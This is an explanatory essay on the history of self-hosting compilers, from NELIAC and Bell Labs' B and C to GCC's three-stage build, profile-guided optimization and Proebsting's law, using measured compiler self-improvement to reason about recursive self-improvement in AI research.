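# What the history of self-hosting compilers shows about tools that improve themselves

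## What is a self-hosting toolchain?

A toolchain is the set of programs that programmers use to turn the code they write into something a computer can run. It is self-hosting when it can build new versions of itself from its own source code. The central tool is the compiler, and since about 1958 programmers have used compilers to produce the next version of those same compilers. This history of more than sixty years of tools helping to make their own successors is relevant to the newer question of what to expect from AI systems that do AI research.

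### Source code, binaries and compilers

A computer's processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to a different instruction. The instructions take the form of numbers, and a file of them is called a binary. People can write binaries by hand, but the work is slow and the result is nearly unreadable. Programmers therefore write source code, such as `total = price + tax`, which is text in a programming language with its own words, symbols and strict rules.

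A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary. For the line above, it would produce one instruction to fetch the price, one to add the tax, and one to store the sum. People read, discuss and change the source code, while the machine runs the binary. Someone with only the binary can use the program but will have great trouble finding out how it works.

Many different binaries can carry out the same source code correctly, and some are much faster or smaller than others. An optimizing compiler tries to produce one of the faster or smaller ones. If a program multiplies the same two numbers a million times, an optimizing compiler can produce a binary that multiplies them once and reuses the answer, without changing the program's results.

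Programmers use a compiler with several other tools. An assembler translates assembly language, a readable notation for single machine instructions, into the numbers that encode those instructions. A linker joins separately compiled pieces into one program. A large program may consist of thousands of source files, so programmers also use a build system, which runs the other tools on the files in the right order and skips whatever has not changed. In GCC, the compiler collection of the free-software project GNU, one master file of instructions coordinates the build. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the build includes compiling the compiler with itself and then using the new compiler to build the libraries, which contain ready-made code that other programs rely on.

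### Writing a compiler in its own language

A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary. Its own source code can be written in the language it translates, so the compiler can compile itself. Once a working binary exists, programmers can change the compiler's source code and compile it with that binary to get a new one that contains the change. They then use the new binary to compile the next version.

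The first round is difficult because there is no binary to run yet. Programmers call the solution bootstrapping, after the image of pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps, though in practice they always start with some earlier or simpler tool. According to Rust's *What Bootstrapping does*, the language's developers wrote their first compiler in another language, OCaml. Programmers have also translated a first compiler by hand, or produced it on a different machine that already had a compiler.

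A self-hosting toolchain can also develop in small steps. In *Compiler Quest*, Lynn starts with a crude compiler whose only merit is that it can build itself, and uses it to build a second that accepts a more comfortable notation. The second compiler is seriously flawed because its output roughly doubles in size with every variable in a function. Lynn then writes a better translation method into the source of a third compiler, which the second can still build despite its flaw.

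Once the new compiler works, its developers can discard the one they first used to build it. The Rust developers abandoned their original OCaml compiler long ago, and a new Rust compiler is now normally built with a slightly older one. Its source code can therefore use only features that the older compiler already accepts. An early Rust project page, *Note compiler snapshots*, works through the awkward case of renaming a basic keyword from "fn" to "func". The developers first make a transitional compiler that accepts only the new word, though its own source still uses the old one. Then they replace the word throughout the source and compile the result with the transitional compiler.

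### From NELIAC to Rust

Lynn notes that Corrado Böhm's 1951 doctoral thesis presented a high-level language that could compile itself. The first language to do so in regular use was probably NELIAC, which the US Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego developed as a dialect of the early programming language Algol. *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961) dates the original system to 1958 and traces every later NELIAC system back to it through bootstrapping.

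*Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* (Masterson, 1960) describes how the laboratory moved the compiler from one machine to another. The compiler ran on a Univac computer called the Countess. The programmers used it to generate a second version that still ran on the Countess but produced binaries for the Control Data 1604. They then used the second version to generate a third, which ran on the 1604. Rosen's 1964 survey, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *ALGOL 58 implementations and dialects*, gave this as a reason for describing the compiler in its own language, because it made it easy to use one computer's compiler to produce another's. The Navy wanted a compiler it could move between machines, rather than one that improved by working on itself.

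The computer maker Burroughs followed with an Algol compiler for its B5000 machine. The team began programming in earnest in the summer of 1962 and finished about September 1963, though histories often date the compiler to 1961, when the project was getting under way. They first wrote a small kernel of the compiler in a low-level language, assembled it on an older Burroughs computer, and tested it on a simulated B5000 because the real one did not work yet. Once the kernel could compile itself repeatedly, they gave up the low-level language for good.

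At MIT, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin had an easier start because LISP, the language they were compiling, already had an interpreter, a program that runs source code directly without first producing a binary. They wrote their compiler in LISP and ran it under the interpreter to translate its own source code into a binary. *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual* (Levin, 1962) credits both men with the compiler and mentions an earlier LISP compiler by Robert Brayton.

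NELIAC was self-hosting before the Hart and Levin compiler, which some accounts call the first. In a memo that Olsen quotes in *The First Lisp Compiler*, Hart and Levin claimed only that theirs was the first compiler to compile itself "by being executed interpretively". Olsen thinks Donald Knuth's RUNCIBLE might have done even that earlier.

Most of today's system software has roots in work done at Bell Labs. Martin Richards designed a small language called BCPL in the mid-1960s, and Ken Thompson cut it down to fit a DEC PDP-7 with 8,192 words of memory, naming the result B. Ritchie (1993) recalls in *The Development of the C Language* that Thompson first got B working with TMG, a language for writing compilers, and then rewrote B in itself. Doug McIlroy had also rewritten TMG in itself, after first writing it in assembly language, according to Ritchie (2002) in *bringing up the fist C compiler*,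 a message to a mailing list.

Memory was so tight that each feature Thompson added to B made the compiler so large that it barely fit. When he rewrote the compiler to use the feature, it shrank again. In 1971 Dennis Ritchie began to extend B and wrote a compiler for it that produced machine instructions instead of the old compiler's slower, partly interpreted code. By early 1973 the language, now called C, was essentially complete, and that summer the group rewrote the core of the Unix operating system in it.

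GCC, which appeared in 1987 as a C compiler, can compile its own source code. Newer languages have tended to start with compilers written in other languages, then switch to compilers written in their own once they could. Rust's compiler moved from OCaml to Rust around 2011, and Go's moved from C to Go in 2015.

An operating system can also host itself, once its developers can write, build and test it on a machine that is running it. By Ritchie's account, Unix reached this point when the PDP-7 had a primitive kernel, an editor, an assembler, a command interpreter and a few utilities. Until then, Thompson had written its programs on a larger computer, a GE-635, and carried them to the PDP-7 on paper tape. Build tools follow the same pattern. Part of Rust's build system is written in Rust, so the older compiler first builds that part, which then directs the building of the new compiler.

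### The three-stage build

When someone builds GCC for the machine they are working on, the build system by default compiles it three times from the same source code. The compiler already on the machine, which developers call stage 0, builds stage 1. Stage 1 builds stage 2, and stage 2 builds stage 3. The build system then compares stages 2 and 3.

Compilation is repeated because the binary's speed and size depend on which compiler translated the source. The source code determines what the binary does, but the translating compiler determines its exact instructions.

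| Binary | Builder | Behaviour set by | Exact instructions set by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | New source | Old compiler's methods |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | New source | New source's methods |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | New source | New source's methods |

Stage 1 therefore translates programs using the new methods, but the old compiler produced stage 1's own machine code, so stage 1 is slow if the old compiler optimized badly. Stage 2 is the first compiler binary built using the new methods, and it is the one Rust distributes to users. In their daily work, Rust's developers usually stop at stage 1 because a full stage 2 build takes a long time, and they treat stage 3 as an optional check.

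A little notation shows why stages 2 and 3 ought to agree. Write S for the new source code, C₀ for the old compiler, and Cₙ(S) for the binary that compiler Cₙ produces from S. Then:

C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S), C₃ = C₂(S).

If the old compiler translates S correctly, C₁ behaves as S prescribes. If C₁ also translates S correctly, C₂ behaves the same way. C₁ and C₂ are usually different binaries because different compilers produced them, but since they behave the same way, they must produce the same binary from S, so C₂ = C₃. A fourth round changes nothing, because C₄ = C₃(S) = C₂(S) = C₃. This state, in which another round of self-compilation gives back the same binary, is a fixed point. Once a compiler reaches it, any improvement has to come from a change to the source code or the build settings.

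The process tolerates some kinds of error at the start. In the early 1960s, Val Schorre translated a compiler called META II into machine form by hand and left out a redundant instruction, so the hand-made version did not quite match what the compiler would have produced. It still produced a correct compiler, which reproduced itself exactly when it compiled itself.

According to the GCC installation instructions, a mismatch between stages 2 and 3 normally means that stage 2 has compiled the compiler incorrectly, a potentially serious bug that the builder should investigate and report. The original fault may lie in an older compiler that mistranslated stage 1, and GCC provides for a fourth stage to help work around this. A mismatch doesn't always indicate a bug, because the argument above assumes that a compiler given the same input always writes the same file. On a few systems the compiled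 files always appear different, so the comparison is useless there.

Agreement between the builds is good evidence that the compiler can translate one large, intricate program, itself, without breaking it. It is weaker evidence that the compiler handles other programs correctly, because the comparison doesn't test language features that the compiler's source never uses, or languages that GCC compiles but isn't written in, such as Fortran. For this reason, OSDev Wiki's *Building GCC*, a guide for people who write operating systems, includes a separate set of tests to run after the third build.

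A match between stages 2 and 3 also can't reveal a mistake that every stage makes in the same way. If the source code contains a wrong rule for rounding numbers, all three stages will apply it, and stages 2 and 3 can still match perfectly. The same is true of a flaw in the old binary that copies itself into each new one without appearing in the source, a possibility that Thompson later made famous. The comparison doesn't measure quality either. A new version whose output runs at half the speed of the old version's will reach its fixed point as reliably as a better one.

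### What "improves itself" can mean

The phrase "a tool that improves itself" can mean several things when applied to a compiler that builds its own next version, and evidence that a compiler improves itself in one sense is often no evidence that it does so in another.

A tool may improve only by running faster, with no change to its output. GCC has an optional build that does this for the compiler. The build system makes a version of GCC that counts how often each part of its code runs, has that version compile a compiler, and uses the counts to optimize the final version. In experiments with GCC 3.3, the final version compiled C programs about 7 percent faster.

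A tool may also produce better output, which for a compiler means translated programs that run faster or take up less room. This can slow the compiler, because searching for a better translation takes time. According to Rosen, NELIAC's makers wanted very fast compiling even if the compiled programs were worse. But a self-hosting compiler compiles itself, so better output can also make the compiler faster. Suppose programmers add a new optimization to the compiler's source. Stage 1 can apply it to other programs but was itself compiled without it. Stage 2 is compiled with it and may run faster as a result, unless the extra work of optimizing outweighs the gain.

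The three-stage build does not make a compiler better at finding improvements. Stage 2 may be quicker than stage 1, but it contains no optimization that the programmers did not write into the source, and stage 3 adds nothing. Even GCC's self-measuring build follows a procedure that people fixed in advance, and each build uses only the counts it gathered itself. Thompson's work on B comes closer, since each new feature helped him fit the next version into memory, but Thompson thought of the features himself. A faster or more convenient compiler may well help its programmers reach their next idea sooner. That loop would still depend on people, and we would need evidence to tell how strong it is.

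Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is this last kind: a system improves itself and, in doing so, gets better at making the next improvement. A compiler that doubles its own speed every year because its programmers keep finding new optimizations does not meet the second requirement. The history of compilers therefore needs to be tested separately against all three meanings: faster running, better output, and a growing ability to find the next improvement.

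## How much does a compiler gain by compiling itself?

An optimizing compiler that compiles itself usually gets faster the first time but not after that. Programmers who built compilers with the best available techniques have measured speed gains from about 7 percent, for an old version of GCC, to about 40 percent, for a version of Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler. There is little evidence that repeating the process with the same techniques makes the compiler any faster.

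### One useful round

When an optimizing compiler compiles itself, the new binary runs faster or uses less memory, but it finds the same optimizations and produces the same output as the old one, because the compiler must preserve what a program computes.

Suppose programmers add an optimization that makes compiled programs run 10 percent faster. Stage 1, which the old compiler built without the optimization, takes 110 seconds to compile the compiler's source. Stages 2 and 3 each take 100 seconds, so the whole gain from self-compilation comes between stages 1 and 2.

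Early C programmers saw this gain as saved memory. In *On the uniqueness of DMR's C compiler*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, McIlroy (2024) recalled that when Ritchie added an optimization to his C compiler, the source code grew but the binary "might even shrink". McIlroy compared it with Digitek's Fortran compilers of the 1960s, which ran under an interpreter to save space, so generating better machine code for customers' programs did not improve the compilers themselves. Thompson had shrunk his B compiler by rewriting it to use each new feature, whereas Ritchie only had to recompile his. McIlroy gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

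A new optimization can also speed up a compiler whatever language it is written in, even if it never compiles itself. Winalski (2024), replying to McIlroy, pointed out that an early optimization may remove code from the program being compiled, which leaves less for the later phases to process.

A measurement from the Rust project separates the two effects. The Rust compiler, rustc, uses LLVM to generate machine code, and the project builds LLVM with another copy of LLVM. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (Kobzol, 2022) describes upgrading the copy that does the building from version 13.0.0 to 14.0.2. Compilation speed hardly changed, but rustc's peak memory use fell by 4.75 percent on average and by 12.34 percent in the best case. This is roughly the gain from compiling the tool once with a newer version of itself.

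### A search that runs out of time

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used the optimizing compiler as an example of a tool that works on itself without improving faster and faster. He argued, as above, that the compiler's improvements to itself don't change its logic, so they don't make it any better at improving itself.

He granted one exception, a compiler that searches through so many possible optimizations that it never has time to finish and applies whatever it has found when the time runs out. A faster binary of this compiler would find more optimizations in the same time and produce a better binary than the one before, so a second round would add something.

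Yudkowsky supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20 percent faster. In the second round it can therefore search 20 percent further in the same time, and it finds 20 percent more speed-up, which raises the total from 20 to 24 percent. The third round brings the total to 24.8 percent. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before (4 points, then 0.8, then 0.16), so the total never passes 25 percent.

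The general rule needs two numbers. Write g for the gain from the first round, and k, the feedback gain, for the share of one round's improvement that returns as improvement in the next. The total gain is then

g + gk + gk² + gk³ + … = g(1 + k + k² + k³ + …).

If T is the sum in brackets, multiplying T by k gives the same series without its first term. So kT = T − 1, and T = 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. In Yudkowsky's example g and k are both 0.2, so the total gain is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The final speed is 1.25 times the original, which equals 1/(1 − k) here because g equals k.

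The limit depends heavily on k. With the same first gain of 20 percent, a k of 0.5 would give 40 percent in total and a k of 0.9 would give 200 percent. At k = 1 the series has no limit. Each round would add as much as the one before, so the compiler's speed would go from 1.2 to 1.4 to 1.6 times the original and so on. Above 1, each round would add more than the last, and the growth would be exponential. If k were 1.1, the gains would be 20 points, then 22, then 24.2.

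Yudkowsky assumed that search time converts evenly into speed, which he called unrealistic. The assumption probably overstates the compiler's gains. A sensible search tries the most promising optimizations first, so extra time at the end finds less than the same time at the start, and k falls from round to round. If the compiler ever became fast enough to finish its search, k would drop to zero and the ordinary fixed point would return. A compiler with a time-limited search would also be awkward to use, because its output would depend on how busy the machine was, and stages 2 and 3 could differ even without a bug.

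### Building a compiler from measurements of itself

Compiler developers can get a better binary from unchanged source code by using profile-guided optimization (PGO). The fixed-point argument assumes that the source and the build settings alone determine the binary, but PGO also uses a record of how the program behaves in use.

GCC's self-measuring build uses a method that works on any program. Developers run the counting version on typical work, then use the saved counts, called a profile, to guide the final build. For a compiler, the typical work is compiling something, often the compiler's own source. LLVM provides a script that does this for Clang and needs four complete builds. According to LLVM's guide, developers should collect the profile on work that resembles what their users will do, because a profile of Clang compiling for one kind of processor is little help to people who compile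 for another.

Developers often add two more techniques, link-time optimization (LTO) and BOLT. LTO optimizes across the boundaries between separately compiled pieces of a program. BOLT, a tool from Facebook, rearranges the machine code in the finished binary so that frequently run instructions sit close together. This helps because the processor's fastest memory, the cache, holds only a small part of the code at a time.

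*BOLT* (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) describes an optimization that a compiler misses even when it has a profile. Suppose two parts of a program call the same small function, which begins with a yes-or-no test. The answer is always yes for one caller and always no for the other. The compiler copies the function into both places, but a profile tied to the source code has only one set of counts for the test, which comes out at fifty-fifty. The compiler then can't tell which branch to put first in either copy. BOLT works on the finished binary, where the copies are separate, so it can get the right counts for each copy and arrange its branches correctly.

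Several groups have published timings of compilers built in these ways. Panchenko and colleagues tested GCC and Clang by having each build Clang. LLVM's tutorial *Optimizing Clang* times the same job on a 48-core machine. Woerister (2020), in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*, applied PGO to both the Rust part of rustc and the LLVM part, which is written in C++. Yakubova and Meijer (2025), in *BOLT'ed Clang*, measured recent versions of Clang on 64-bit Arm processors. The LLVM project has since adopted PGO for the Clang it distributes to Windows users, according to Phoronix's *LLVM Now Using PGO For Building x86_64 Windows Release Binaries*. In May 2026 a developer writing as peter0x44, in *building a host tuned gcc to make gcc compile faster*, combined PGO with a higher optimization level and instructions specific to the developer's processor.

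| Compiler and techniques | Compared with | Gain in compiling speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.3, PGO | GCC 3.3 without PGO | about 7% faster | GCC |
| GCC 8.2, PGO and BOLT | GCC 8.2 with PGO | 7.45% faster | Panchenko and colleagues |
| GCC 16, PGO and tuning to one machine | Arch Linux's GCC, built with LTO | 12–24% improvement | peter0x44 |
| Clang, PGO | Clang without PGO | 20% less time, as users report it | LLVM |
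| Clang 6, PGO, LTO and BOLT | Clang 6 with PGO and LTO | 15.0% faster | Panchenko and colleagues |
| Clang 7, PGO and LTO | plain Clang 7 | 253 s down to 203 s | LLVM |
| Clang 7, PGO, LTO and BOLT | Clang 7 with PGO and LTO | 203 s down to 180 s | LLVM |
| Clang for Windows, PGO | Clang for Windows without PGO | about 22% faster | Phoronix |
| Clang 20, PGO, LTO and BOLT | standard Clang 20 | 27% faster | Yakubova and Meijer |
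| rustc, PGO | rustc without PGO | 10–16% less time | Woerister |

The gain depends as much on the baseline as on the technique. Panchenko and colleagues found that BOLT sped up a compiler by up to 52.1 percent if it had been built without PGO and LTO, but by only up to 20.4 percent if it had been built with them. The savings from these techniques partly overlap. On plain Clang 7, PGO and LTO together saved about 50 seconds out of 253, and BOLT alone saved slightly more. If the savings were independent, all three techniques together would have brought the time down to 163 seconds or less. The measured time was 180 seconds, which is still about 40 percent faster than the plain build and the largest overall gain in the table.

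Most of this speedup comes from arranging the compiler's code better, since the compiler executes nearly as many instructions as before. In the Clang 7 test, BOLT reduced the number of instructions executed by only 0.3 percent, but it reduced instruction cache misses by about a third. Woerister nearly gave up on PGO for rustc because it reduced the instruction count by only about 5 percent, but then he measured build times and found that they had fallen by 10 to 16 percent. He ran each test twenty times to reduce noise, though only on one machine, and warned that another processor might give quite different numbers.

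Woerister's results also show that speeding up one part of the compiler can make little difference to the total time. When the compiler fully optimized one of his test programs, it spent more than 80 percent of its time in LLVM, so a 5 percent improvement to the part written in Rust could save only about 1 percent of the total. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a job helps the whole only in proportion to that part's share of the time.

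A profile can also fit the training work too closely. The Clang 7 binary that BOLT had tuned on Clang's own source took 11 percent less time to build Clang, but only 7 percent less to build the database server mysqld. Yakubova and Meijer found that BOLT sometimes slowed Clang versions before 20. Clang took 4 percent longer to compile SQLite, a database written in C, perhaps because the training had used modern C++. Kobzol noted a related problem in the Rust figures, where developers had trained rustc on some of the programs they later used to test it. Gains measured on a compiler's own source code are therefore likely to be somewhat larger than those its users see.

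### Does a second round help?

Developers who put the finished, profile-guided compiler through the whole procedure again should expect almost no further speedup. The profile records how often each branch in the source runs during the training work. The faster compiler takes the same branches as the slower one, so it yields essentially the same profile, which leads to essentially the same binary. The counts vary a little between runs, so the binaries may not match bit for bit, but this variation doesn't tend to make the second one faster.

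The published attempts to go further used more training data or an extra technique, and most gained little. Kobzol improved the training for rustc and its LLVM five times in 2022. The first change, which trained LLVM on real-world packages instead of a single library, cut the number of instructions by 2.48 percent on average. The next four each cut it by 0.34 to 0.75 percent. Yakubova and Meijer improved Clang 19 by another 6 percent by adding C programs to the training, but the same addition made no difference to Clang 20, whose standard training was already better.

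The closest thing to a second round is a method that profiles a compiler again after PGO, this time keeping separate counts for each caller of a function. It requires another rebuild. Kobzol got mixed results with it in 2022 and no gain the next year. After talking to BOLT's developers, Kobzol concluded that BOLT already did the same job (Kobzol 2023, *How to improve Rust compiler's CI in 2023*).

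New techniques gained more than repeating old ones. After the small gains from retraining, LTO cut rustc's instruction count by another 4.10 percent on average. LTO became possible when a developer worked out how to apply it to rustc's main library, and BOLT became usable on rustc's copy of LLVM only after BOLT's developers fixed a series of crashes. People found these improvements, and the faster compiler helped only by saving its developers some waiting time.

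Even that saving is doubtful, because the procedure has to rebuild the compiler several times. At the start of 2022 an optimized Linux build of rustc took about an hour and a half. By February 2023 it took two and a half hours, partly because of what Kobzol had added to make rustc faster for its users. Contributors had to wait that long before they could measure the speed of a proposed change. Kobzol then spent months removing unnecessary steps, including two complete rebuilds of rustc.

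LTO also led to a faulty rustc on Windows, which broke some ordinary programs. The fault went unnoticed for several months and reached a stable release because the project's tests ran on compilers built without the full set of optimizations. Kobzol added a test of the finished, optimized compiler, and the project turned LTO off on Windows.

Kobzol gives a good reason to improve the build procedure anyway. If a programmer speeds up one piece of the compiler by hand, the gain disappears when someone rewrites that piece. A better build procedure applies to every later version with no further effort. But it speeds up each version by about the same amount, and Kobzol says the number of build techniques is limited. On this evidence, k is close to zero for a fixed set of techniques.

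### A program specializer run on itself

A partial evaluator, or specializer, is a purer case of a program that improves programs, including itself. It takes a program and part of that program's input, and produces a new version with that input built in. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2016) gives the example of a program that raises any number to any power. If the power is always 2, the specializer can turn it into a program that only squares numbers and so has less to do each time it runs.

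In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura saw that a specializer could produce compilers. Write mix(p, x) for the program that results from specializing program p to the input x. Futamura's three steps, now known as the Futamura projections, are:

1. mix(interpreter, program) = compiled program
2. mix(mix, interpreter) = compiler
3. mix(mix, mix) = compiler generator

The first step works because an interpreter takes two inputs, a program and the data for that program. The specializer builds the program into the interpreter. The result needs only the data and does what the program did without reading and decoding the source each time, so the specializer has in effect compiled the program.

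Compiling many programs this way means running mix repeatedly with the same interpreter. Since the interpreter never changes, a second copy of mix can build it into the first. The result is a compiler, which takes a program and returns a compiled version. The third step applies the same idea again. Making compilers for many languages means running mix(mix, interpreter) with a different interpreter each time, while the inner mix stays the same. Building that mix in gives a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

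According to Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, no one fully implemented all three steps of Futamura's idea on a computer until 1985, in Copenhagen. Jones explains that the third step takes a lot of computation but has to run only once. The resulting compiler generator then produces each new compiler much more quickly than mix(mix, interpreter) would.

*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) assumes, for illustration, that each of the three steps brings a tenfold speed-up, and concludes that all three together would bring a thousandfold speed-up. But each step speeds up a different job. The first speeds up running a program, the second speeds up compiling it and the third speeds up making the compiler. Someone who did all three jobs, each ten times faster, would finish ten times sooner rather than a thousand times.

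Jones offers a firmer result, a theorem about a simple language related to LISP. It concerns an interpreter for the language that is written in the language itself and then specialized to a particular program. For a natural choice of interpreter, the result runs at least as fast as the original program would have run directly. Specialization can thus remove all the overhead of interpretation, and Jones adds that researchers have achieved this in practice. The gain can be large if the interpreter was slow, but once that overhead is gone, another round has none left to remove.

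Self-application also reaches a fixed point. By definition, the compiler generator returns mix(mix, x) for any input x. When the input is mix, it returns mix(mix, mix), which is the compiler generator again. A fourth step therefore reproduces the result of the third, much as stage 3 of a compiler build reproduces stage 2.

Ordinary software has made little use of the later steps. Williams and Perugini note that specializers for C, Scheme and Prolog can process themselves, but perform too poorly for the projections to be practical. Graal, a compiler from Oracle Labs, uses the first step to speed up programs while they run. Its specializer is written in Java and processes Java, so in theory it could take the second step, but its designers tuned it so closely to one kind of interpreter that it can't process itself efficiently.

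Williams and Perugini describe one way to get something new out of the compiler generator, by giving it a different specializer. Given a specializer for Python programs, for instance, it produces a compiler generator for interpreters written in Python, but someone has to write that specializer first.

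## How fast has compiled code improved from one generation to the next?

Better compilers have made programs faster only gradually. In most measurements, improved optimization speeds up compiled code by about 1 to 5 percent a year, although a few programs have doubled in speed from one compiler release to another. This pace matters for self-hosting because a compiler that compiles itself gains only the improvements that programmers have already written into its source.

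### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He was playing on Moore's law, which people often quote as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. *What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) describes the law itself as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

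*Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), a blog post, reproduces Proebsting's reasoning. His method was to compile a set of test programs with a good optimizing compiler and time them with optimization on and off. He treated the ratio of the two times as the total contribution of compiler optimization. Proebsting assumed that programs ran about 4 times as fast with optimization, and that people had been working on it for about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years. He hadn't measured either number, and according to Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, he chose them so that the answer would be 18.

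Speed that doubles in 18 years grows by about 3.9 percent a year (2^(1/18) ≈ 1.039). Proebsting compared this with about 60 percent a year for hardware. At that rate, speed increases by a factor of about 4,700 in 18 years. He concluded that work on optimization makes only a marginal difference and that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive.

The comparison with hardware is out of date. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) quotes Bill Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, who had predicted that the speed of a single stream of instructions would grow by 19 percent a year but later found it was closer to 5 percent, a figure the post considers a little low. If 5 percent was right, compilers, at 3.9 percent, were no longer far behind.

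Over the longer run, hardware has contributed far more than compilers. In *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, Henning (2021) ran a set of test programs from 1989 on one core of a modern server processor, using GCC 10.2. He estimated that the core was 17,826 times as fast as the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. That speedup includes gains from both hardware and compilers. If Proebsting's law had held for all 43 years, compilers would account for a factor of about 5.

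### Scott's test of the law

Kevin Scott, at the University of Virginia, carried out the experiment that Proebsting had only imagined. He used SPEC95, a set of benchmarks (standard test programs) from an industry body called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. He took the optimized speeds from the best results the manufacturer had published for a nearly identical machine, reasonably assuming that a vendor picks the settings that make its product look best. He measured the unoptimized speeds by compiling the programs himself with optimization switched off.

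Eight of the programs work mainly with whole numbers, or integers, among them a file compressor, a program that plays Go, and GCC. With optimization they ran 3.3 times as fast on average. Nine others do scientific calculations with fractional, or floating-point, numbers, and they ran 8.1 times as fast. Scott dated the start of optimization research to 1955 and calculated yearly gains of about 2.8 percent for the integer programs and 4.9 percent for the floating-point ones. If useful research began only in the mid-1960s, the integer figure rises to 3.6 percent. He concluded that the law was probably true and, for ordinary programs, slightly overstated the gains from compilers.

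Two of the nine programs raise the floating-point average because they ran about 17 times as fast with optimization. The other seven averaged 5.6 times as fast. Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with GNU's Fortran compiler, but the optimized results came from the manufacturer, so some of the speedup may come from the difference between the two compilers.

Scott's result for GCC is the most useful one for the history of self-hosting, because GCC is itself a compiler. It ran 2.8 times as fast when compiled with optimization as without. By Proebsting's reasoning, some 45 years of research had produced that speedup.

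Scott pointed out that the "unoptimized" baseline programs were already partly optimized. Even with optimization switched off, the manufacturer's C compiler cleaned up short runs of wasteful instructions and chose among alternative instructions by comparing their efficiency. The ratio therefore understates the total improvement from compiler research. Scott stood by his conclusion because both techniques were old; researchers had described versions of them by the late 1950s and mid-1960s.

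Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, reject the method altogether because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. If developers improve the code that a compiler produces with optimization off, the ratio falls, though nobody's programs have become slower. A single ratio also gives only an average over the whole period, so Scott would have got the same answer if progress had been rapid until 1975 and negligible afterwards.

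### Old compilers against new ones

A better test changes only the compiler and keeps the machine and programs the same. Lopes and Regehr note that this is easy over a few years but hard over decades, because every version of the compiler has to support the same machine and benchmarks. They suspect that even an estimate of 4 percent improvement a year is too high.

Kapoulkine (2022) ran into the difficulty in a blog post also called *On Proebsting's Law*. He wanted to test the first release of LLVM, but it crashed on one of his source files, so he compared LLVM 2.7, from April 2010, with LLVM 11, from August 2020. LLVM 2.7 was the first release whose Clang could compile C++. He tested them on meshoptimizer, a library of about 8,500 lines that reorganizes and compresses 3D models.

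Proebsting's law predicts a speed-up of 50 percent over ten and a half years. Kapoulkine found that most of the code ran 10 to 20 percent faster. At the usual optimization level, ten of the twelve algorithms in his main comparison were faster, and the most improved took 26 percent less time. The other two were 4 and 5 percent slower, which he said was not a measurement error.

He suggested, half seriously, that the law should read 50 years instead of 18, "And The Interval Keeps Growing". When speed grows by a factor G in t years, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln G. A gain of 15 percent in 10.5 years therefore gives 10.5 × 0.693 / 0.140, or about 52 years, which supports his figure of 50. At the ends of his range, the doubling time is about 76 years for a gain of 10 percent and 40 years for a gain of 20 percent. A geometric average over the twelve algorithms gives a gain of 13 percent and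 a doubling time of 60 years. His data can't show that the interval keeps growing, because two releases give only one rate.

Kapoulkine warned that the test was neither rigorous nor scientific. He spent an evening on it and used one library, which programmers had already tuned by hand with the help of profiles, leaving a compiler less to improve than in ordinary code. LLVM 2.7 also lacked automatic vectorization, which rewrites loops to use instructions that handle several numbers at once, and some programs must have gained a lot when LLVM acquired it. Kapoulkine gave this little weight because he found the technique so unreliable. Clang 11 could not vectorize any of four simple loops that seemed ideal for it.

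With optimization on, LLVM 11 also took 2.2 times as long as LLVM 2.7 to compile the library, and the compiled library was about 25 percent larger. With optimization off, LLVM 11 took only 13 percent longer, so most of the slowdown came from the optimizer, which did far more work for a modest improvement in the compiled code.

When a compiler compiles itself, a binary that runs 15 percent faster can't make up for more than twice as much work in each compilation. LLVM therefore became slower over this decade, even though its output improved.

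Derek Jones, who studies data about software development, found equally small gains in GCC. His *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* uses measurements by Vladimir Makarow, who compiled the SPEC2000 benchmarks with nine GCC releases from 2003 to 2010 and ran them on one computer. The integer programs became about 0.6 percent faster per release when compiled for 32-bit processors. For 64-bit processors, where Makarow tested only the last six releases, they became 1.4 percent faster per release. Releases came out roughly a year apart, so speed would take about 116 years to double at the lower rate and 50 years at the higher.

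The results look very different for floating-point programs written in C, whose 32-bit versions gained 12 percent per release. That estimate is imprecise, and the suite has only four such programs. The 64-bit versions gained 1.4 percent.

The benchmarks again include a fixed old copy of GCC. That copy ran 11 percent faster when compiled with the 2010 release than with the 2003 release, a gain of about 1.5 percent a year. This almost directly measures how much seven years of better optimization sped up a compiler itself. Between some releases, the copy got slower.

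Derek Jones wrote that either GCC's new optimizations had made no significant difference, or the usual way of measuring them had stopped being reliable. GCC's developers had known the SPEC programs for years and had probably already tuned the compiler to them, so newer optimizations may have been meant for other kinds of code. Testing at the standard optimization level may also understate the progress. In GCC 4.5, that level switched on only 91 of 174 optimization options and left out whole-program optimization, which the developers had recently worked on. Makarow also ran each program only once, although SPEC's rules require three runs.

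### Releases from 2024 to 2026

More recent measurements show larger gains. Tamar Christina of the chip designer Arm reported in *GCC 15* (2025) that the new release improved results on the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks by 3 to 5 percent. GCC publishes a major release about once a year, so this is roughly the rate Proebsting proposed.

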